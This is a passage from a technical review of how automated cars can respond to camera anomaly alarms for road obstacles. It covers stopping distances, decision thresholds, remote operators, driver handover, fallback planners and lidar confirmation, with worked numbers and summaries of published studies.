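If rain raises all scores by the same amount, raising the threshold to match removes the extra false alarms without missing more obstacles. In the dark, where obstacles may score lower, the same correction would miss half of the obstacle pixels. Engineers can't identify which case applies using only recordings of empty roads, so they also need footage of obstacles in each condition. Where the scores of road and obstacle pixels overlap too much, the monitor can still trigger a different response, such as driving more slowly.

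The software could also compute the threshold from the current image, for instance as three standard deviations above the mean score of the road area. The threshold then adjusts immediately to any weather, but a large obstacle can push it above the obstacle's own score. Suppose an overturned trailer covers 40% of the road area and scores 5, while the rest of the road scores 0. The mean is then 2 and the standard deviation about 2.4, so the threshold rises to about 9.3 and the software misses the trailer. Using the median, or scores from the seconds before the trailer came into view, would reduce this problem.

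The evidence for such monitors is still indirect, because Gao, Yan and He used $P$ to adapt the network, not to set a threshold. On Road Anomaly, mixing the stored statistics with those of the image according to $P$ gave an AP of 59%, compared with about 48% with the stored statistics alone and 49% with the image statistics alone. This suggests that $P$ carries useful information about domain shift, but it does not show how reliably $P$ would recognise a scene in which the anomaly score fails.

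A whole-image average can also miss a local change, such as the glare of one oncoming car. It can react to scenes that cause no trouble, such as gravel, which hardly appears in Cityscapes but was the easiest surface for one method on *RoadObstacle21*. The monitor therefore needs to be tested against the error rates of the detector it supervises.

Separate thresholds also require more testing. If dry days, rain, night and snow each had their own threshold, the engineer would need to drive in each condition for the roughly 300 hours without a false alarm calculated earlier.

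## Using alarms to slow, stop or hand over

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond in time and the benefit of responding outweighs the harm done by false alarms. The software can slow the vehicle, brake it to a stop or hand control to a person. A stop needs an early alarm that is fairly likely to be right, because needless braking on a fast road can cause a crash. Slowing slightly does little harm, so it can start on weaker evidence. A handover needs many seconds of notice, which is rarely available when an obstacle has just come into view.

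### Stopping distance

A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes after a delay $t$ with a deceleration $a$ stops within

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², which is firm braking but much gentler than an emergency stop on dry asphalt. From 100 km/h, the vehicle travels 14 metres before the brakes act and another 96 metres while braking. The last two columns give the size in the image of a box 30 cm wide and high at the total stopping distance, for a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

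| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of the box | Area of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 47 pixels | 2,200 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 31 m | 19 pixels | 370 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 73 m | 8 pixels | 68 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 110 m | 5 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 3 pixels | 11 pixels |

At 100 km/h, the vehicle has to react when the box covers about 30 pixels. The default evaluation of *RoadObstacle21* deletes predictions smaller than 50 pixels. A vehicle using the same filter would ignore the box until it was 85 metres away, and if it started to react there, it would reach the box at 51 km/h. At 130 km/h, the vehicle has to react when the box is smaller than any obstacle in the benchmark, so the published scores provide no direct evidence about detecting it in time.

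LARAD takes 73 milliseconds of the half second to process an image on a fast graphics card, and waiting for a third frame at ten frames a second takes another 200 milliseconds. That leaves less than a quarter of a second for planning and for the brakes to build up pressure.

At 100 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² would shorten the stopping distance to 62 metres, and at that distance the box covers 93 pixels. If snow limited braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle would need 207 metres to stop, and the box would cover only 8 pixels.

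These distances also determine which errors are dangerous. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that missing a vehicle, or detecting one that is not there, may be hazardous close by and harmless far away. They propose a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The template therefore connects a perception component's errors to the risk of a crash by pairing each risky driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it.

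One of their examples counts misses within 20 metres. With the braking assumed above, a vehicle travelling at 39 km/h needs that distance to stop, so a faster vehicle needs a larger zone. For road obstacles, an error should be counted when the system raises no lasting alarm before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance from the obstacle. At 100 km/h, missing the box at 150 metres does no harm if the alarm comes by 110 metres, but detecting it in every frame from 80 metres onwards is too late for a full stop.

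The template also separates the factors that make up the crash rate. Suppose a vehicle meets an obstacle in its lane once every 1,000 hours, detects 5% of them too late, and crashes in half of those cases. That gives one crash every 40,000 hours. An engineer can reduce this rate by improving the detector, or by lowering the speed or braking harder so that a smaller share of detections come too late.

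### Locating the obstacle

The planner also needs to know how far away the obstacle is, and an anomaly map gives only its position in the image. On a flat road, software can estimate the distance from the row where the object touches the ground. If the camera is $h$ metres above the road and has a focal length of $f$ pixels, and the contact point is $y$ pixels below the horizon, then

$$d = \frac{f\,h}{y}.$$

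For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the bottom of a box at 110 metres is 27 pixels below the horizon. A one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by about 4 metres, compared with only about 30 cm for a box at 31 metres. If a bump tilts the camera by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate for the box at 110 metres becomes 98 or 126 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

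Sideways position is easier to measure. One pixel covers 5.5 cm at 110 metres, so the camera can usually show whether an object is inside a 3.5-metre lane if the software has the lane's position.

### Slowing as a first response

Slowing gives the camera more time to collect images before the vehicle has to commit to a stop. For example, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h might first register a rise in anomaly score 150 metres from a box on the road, when the box covers only 16 pixels. The software needs two more seconds of images to confirm the alarm, and braking begins half a second after that.

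If the vehicle keeps its speed during the two-second wait, it has 94 metres left when the software confirms the alarm. It needs 110 metres to stop, so it hits the box at 41 km/h. If it slows at a gentle 1.5 m/s² during the wait, it is down to 89 km/h with 97 metres left. It then needs 89 metres to stop, so it stops 8 metres short of the box.

If the alarm is false, the vehicle can speed up again at 1 m/s² and loses about a quarter of a second. If a false alarm makes the vehicle stop completely from 100 km/h, it loses 17 seconds with the same acceleration, plus the time spent standing, and the stop endangers the traffic behind.

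These unequal costs justify a separate threshold for each response. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $b$ the harm that the response prevents if it is, and $c$ the harm that the response causes if it is not. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With invented values of $b = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$ for slowing, the vehicle should slow once the probability exceeds 0.1%. With $b = 10{,}000$ and $c = 500$ for a stop, it should brake fully only above 4.8%. An anomaly score is not a probability, but the meta-classifier of Chan and colleagues produces one for each region. An engineer would still have to check on ordinary driving that about 5% of regions rated at 5% are real obstacles. On roads where obstacles are rare, a classifier trained on staged scenes will greatly overstate the probability.

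The vehicle can also slow down without any alarm, because the distance at which the detector works reliably sets a safe maximum speed. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right).$$

If tests show that the detector reliably finds the box only within 60 metres at night, the vehicle should drive no faster than 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar scenes could trigger such a limit, giving the vehicle time to stop even if the camera detects an obstacle late.

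### Why a stop can be dangerous

A vehicle that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 100 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the vehicle in front brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at 4.7 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is possible on a dry road. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind would have to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve. The gentle slowing in the previous example would shorten the gap by only 4.5 metres.

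Harder braking therefore makes a late detection less dangerous but a false alarm more dangerous. The software can account for traffic behind the car, since stopping on an empty road is much less risky than stopping in dense traffic. If a vehicle is close behind, slowing early is especially valuable because it reduces the need to brake hard later.

Steering around the object is not always safer. The AAA Foundation estimates that most deaths in crashes involving debris on the roadway followed an evasive manoeuvre. A false alarm that makes the vehicle swerve into another lane could cause the kind of crash the detector is meant to prevent.

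The danger also continues after the stop, since a vehicle standing in a traffic lane is itself a road obstacle.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle that can no longer continue its trip has to bring itself to a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines how privately owned automated cars reach this state and what happens next. Its list of nearly 30 reasons for such a stop includes objects on the roadway, local fog, heavy rain and unreliable sensor data. Either a road-obstacle alarm or a warning that the detector no longer works properly in the current weather could therefore be a reason to stop.

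Kröger and Brettin emphasise that the minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. It is only less risky than the other options available at that moment. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but a vehicle that has just braked for a crate may have no shoulder to use, or may have to cross another lane to reach it.

Regulations cover reaching this state in more detail than leaving it. Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, a vehicle may leave it only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The 2024 standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes its trip. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for the return to traffic in the EU, German, Swiss or US rules, or in the main safety standards.

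A road obstacle fits these conditions poorly. A real obstacle will still be there after the vehicle stops, and somebody has to remove it or approve a path around it. If the alarm was false, a self-check that uses the same anomaly score will probably repeat the mistake, because something like a wet patch looks much the same in the image once the vehicle is stationary. A person looking at the image would often recognise the patch immediately. False alarms that cause a complete stop are therefore likely to require a human even where the rules would accept a self-check.

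In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the stopped vehicle proposes and accepts one. The German rules also let the operator suggest an alternative if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move the vehicle if it cannot move itself.

Remote operators may also make mistakes. They have to understand the vehicle's surroundings from camera images and other data, sometimes while supervising several vehicles or after a long period with nothing to do. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely under these conditions, although they expect experience to reduce them.

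The number of false alarms determines whether remote help is practical. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, one false stop per 100 hours of driving would give operators 100 needless calls a day. At five minutes each, those calls would take a little over eight hours of work. One false stop per hour of driving would mean 10,000 calls and more than 800 hours of work a day.

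### Handing over to the driver

A vehicle can ask a licensed driver on board to take over, but the handover takes too long to replace braking. In ten seconds at 100 km/h, the vehicle covers 278 metres. At that distance, the 30-centimetre box would be about 2 pixels high and cover fewer than 5 pixels in total. If the alarm comes at 110 metres and the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches the box in 4 seconds. Even a driver who took control after 3 seconds would have only 27 metres left.

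The vehicle therefore has to brake first. It can alert the driver at the same time, and the driver may decide how to continue after the stop. If the driver does not respond, the vehicle still has to be able to stop by itself.

Handing over works better for problems that the vehicle can detect well in advance, such as fog or a stretch of road where the detector performs badly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor for such conditions. It uses a camera-based object detector's past errors to learn in which combinations of weather, street type, time of day and image quality the detector is reliable. Its output is a set of readable rules that an engineer can check. The monitor assesses operating conditions and does not score road obstacles.

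Salvi and colleagues judge monitors by how many hazardous situations they prevent and by how much of the time the vehicle can still carry out its task (its availability). They report that their monitor improved safety more than existing ones while preserving availability on the driving data they tested. A monitor that rejected every rainy scene could prevent many errors, but the vehicle would be unusable in the rain. The same two measures would suit a road-obstacle alarm, since a detector that stops the vehicle for every shadow is almost useless in practice, even though it misses very few obstacles.

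Another possibility is to predict when the driver will take over anyway. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of ordinary driving with Level 2 systems, which can assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The benchmark has 162 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. The models used road and cabin video, vehicle data and other signals, but no road-obstacle score.

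At one false alarm per hour, the best model detected 28% of takeovers. Its inputs included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so it often recognised a takeover that had already begun rather than predicting one. In a second test, Wang and colleagues withheld those inputs and ended every recording at least a second before the driver acted. At the same false-alarm rate, the models then predicted at most 2% of takeovers. Observing the driver for up to a minute instead of five seconds did not help much.

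Drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers in the recordings, so the data don't measure how quickly drivers respond to a request to take over. The recordings suggest that a vehicle can't rely on predicting when the driver will intervene from the road scene and the driver's behaviour. If the vehicle's detector has found an obstacle, the vehicle should act on that alarm without waiting for the driver.

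### Simulated driving with perfect knowledge of errors

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* that most research on uncertainty in perception is limited to interpreting images, and that its use for choosing actions "remains largely unstudied". They investigated this use in the CARLA driving simulator with an agent that learned from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

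The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that repeatedly braked. It could accelerate or brake but not steer. The reward favoured speed, especially early in the trip, and collisions were penalised. The agent's input was a segmentation map of the road from above, measuring 4 by 25 cells. The researchers temporarily deleted other vehicles from this map: only the nearest one ahead, both ahead, the one behind, or all three.

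One agent drove with correct maps, a second with faulty maps and no warning, and a third with faulty maps and a signal that identified which vehicles were missing. The second agent learned to drive defensively. The third adapted to the situation and generally finished faster, while still allowing for the risk.

This is a good reason to tell a planner when perception is unreliable, since an agent with that information can be careful only when necessary instead of all the time. But the signal in this experiment was always correct and identified the exact error, while a road-obstacle anomaly score can be high on a harmless puddle and low on a dangerous tyre. The missing objects were also ordinary vehicles, not unknown objects. The experiment therefore shows what perfect knowledge of errors could contribute, and a real score would contribute less.

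### When caution stops the vehicle from making progress

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested a fallback layer that replaced the planner's path with a predefined one when the planner was too uncertain about which path to take. This seems safer than only informing the planner. The layer did not use a road-obstacle score.

The planner rates 8,192 possible paths and normally takes the best. The fallback paths were the 20 with the best average scores. Whenever uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the layer substituted the fallback path closest to the planner's choice. The test used recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores the path planned for the next four seconds. The table shows the range of results for four ways of measuring uncertainty.

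| Measure, higher is better | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.1–99.7 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 97.8 | 99.2–99.5 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2–13.2 |
| Overall driving score | 90.3 | 63.1–65.9 |

The fallback made the paths slightly safer, but the vehicle hardly moved. The overall score doesn't reflect how severe this is, because progress counts for five twelfths of one part of the formula. A vehicle that made no progress but got full marks on everything else would still score 58.

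A different threshold or better fallback paths might have let the vehicle make more progress. The result still shows why engineers should measure progress as well as avoided collisions when they judge an emergency response. A planner that stops whenever it is uncertain can look very safe in a test that does not measure whether the vehicle reaches its destination.

Sima and colleagues achieved a better balance by using the same kind of uncertainty to adjust the planner during the drive. Their method groups the paths by direction and makes small changes to the network so it favours one direction more clearly. It scored 92.6 overall. They also suggest using the uncertainty measure to alert human drivers.

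A planner's uncertainty about its path cannot replace an anomaly score. If the label map shows a cardboard box as road, a planner that relies on the map may assign low uncertainty to driving straight ahead.

### Changing the plan without overriding it

An alarm can also change the planner's settings while the planner still chooses the path. *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in simulation. A small vision-language model checks for unusual behaviour, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road. If enough of its recent checks agree, a second model chooses a strategy, such as yielding or following cautiously. The strategy changes the planner's minimum distance from obstacles, preferred speed and several other settings.

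The planner still calculates a path that the vehicle can physically follow. A minimum holding time prevents it from switching rapidly between strategies. Huang and colleagues report larger safety margins than with earlier planners, but their signal concerns the behaviour of known road users and is not a road-obstacle score.

The same design would suit a first response to an obstacle alarm, because a lower preferred speed is easy to reverse. But the trigger would have to be faster. It runs at most three times a second, so three checks in a row take about 0.7 seconds, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 19 metres. Huang and colleagues also describe an earlier planner, OCP, that uses a large vision model only after detecting an unknown object. This is closer to how an anomaly score would be used, but they criticise OCP for treating all behaviour of a given object as equally important.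 That criticism matters more for pedestrians than for a stationary crate.

### Preventing alarms from switching on and off

If the anomaly score hovers around a single threshold, the vehicle can alternate between braking and accelerating. Two thresholds prevent this. The alarm starts when the score exceeds the upper threshold and ends only when the score falls below the lower one.

With a single threshold of 8, the scores 8.2, 7.8, 8.1 and 7.9 would switch the alarm on and off twice. If the alarm started above 8 and stopped only below 6, the same scores would produce one continuous alarm. Adding the lower threshold alone would not reduce the number of false-alarm frames, because it keeps an alarm active for longer. To reduce them, the engineer also has to set the upper threshold high enough that harmless fluctuations seldom start an alarm.

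Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, tested such a filter during 30 minutes of ordinary driving in CARLA. It cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. They applied it to warnings about situations with special traffic rules, such as a stopped school bus, roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle, rather than to road-obstacle scores.

The remaining 0.98% amounts to about 35 seconds of false alarm per hour. At ten frames a second, the test had about 176 false-alarm frames, which could have formed one long alarm or many short ones. Cheng and colleagues consider the filtered signal stable enough to use in a driving system, but a vehicle that braked for several short false alarms an hour would be hard to accept. They also do not compare detection with and without the filter, so it is unclear how often the filter causes missed or delayed warnings.

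Cheng and colleagues did not connect the signal to braking in this test, and they leave slowing, replanning and handover to future work. None of these driving studies connected a segmentation network's anomaly score to the brakes, so their results cannot show how often a vehicle that braked on such a score would stop needlessly or too late.

### Confirmation by lidar

Lidar could check a camera alarm before the vehicle brakes hard. It uses laser pulses to measure distance directly, which is difficult with a single camera. It also does not depend on daylight and can distinguish a flat shadow from an object that rises above the road.

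Suppose only 2% of camera alarms are real, and that lidar confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Of 1,000 alarms, lidar would confirm 18 of the 20 real obstacles and 49 of the 980 false ones. Real obstacles would make up 27% of the confirmed alarms, compared with 2% of all camera alarms, which is enough to justify a much stronger response. These numbers depend on the two sensors making different mistakes. A plastic bag could trigger both, even though the vehicle could drive over it.

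The published lidar tests are harder because a network must search the whole scan for unknown objects without the camera indicating where to look. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, a typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to unknown objects. The best of five methods had an AP of 5.2% and an FPR95 of 58%. The evaluation covers only objects within 50 metres that have at least five points. With the braking assumed earlier, a car can stop within 50 metres from 65 km/h but not from motorway speed.

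*DriveOSS*, a newer set of recordings that includes night, rain and snow, has similar results. The method with the lowest FPR95, 33%, had an AP of 4.4%, and the method with the highest AP, 12.6%, had an FPR95 of 100%. When the researchers set each method's threshold on separate recordings, as an engineer would have to, the overlap between flagged points and real unknown objects was at most about 1%.

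Training a lidar network together with camera images does not guarantee a better obstacle alarm. Adding the images lowered average precision for all five anomaly scores with one network and raised it for all five with another, though never above 2%. One network became more accurate on the known classes in familiar scenes but worse at separating unknown objects from known ones.

These results are weak evidence of how well lidar can confirm a camera alarm, because the lidar check only has to establish whether something solid rises above the road at the place the camera has flagged, not whether the object is unknown. In one STU failure, the network confidently labelled a chair on the road as another vehicle. That counts as a miss in a test of anomaly scores, but it would still confirm a camera alarm, since either object is a reason to brake.

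Even this becomes difficult at long range. A lidar with 128 beams spread evenly over 45 degrees, measuring in 2,048 directions per turn, would place an average of about five points per scan on a 30-centimetre box at 31 metres, the stopping distance from 50 km/h. At 110 metres, the average is 0.4, so most scans miss the box. Combining ten scans would give about five points, but at ten scans a second this would take one second, during which the vehicle would travel 28 metres. A lidar that concentrates its beams near the horizon would do better.

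The software should therefore not cancel a distant camera alarm just because lidar finds nothing. An empty lidar result at that range is weak evidence that the road is clear, and the vehicle can keep slowing gently while both sensors collect more data. At 31 metres, several scans without raised points are much stronger evidence against a box, though not against a flat object such as a thin metal plate. An alarm that lidar confirms at either distance justifies firm braking.
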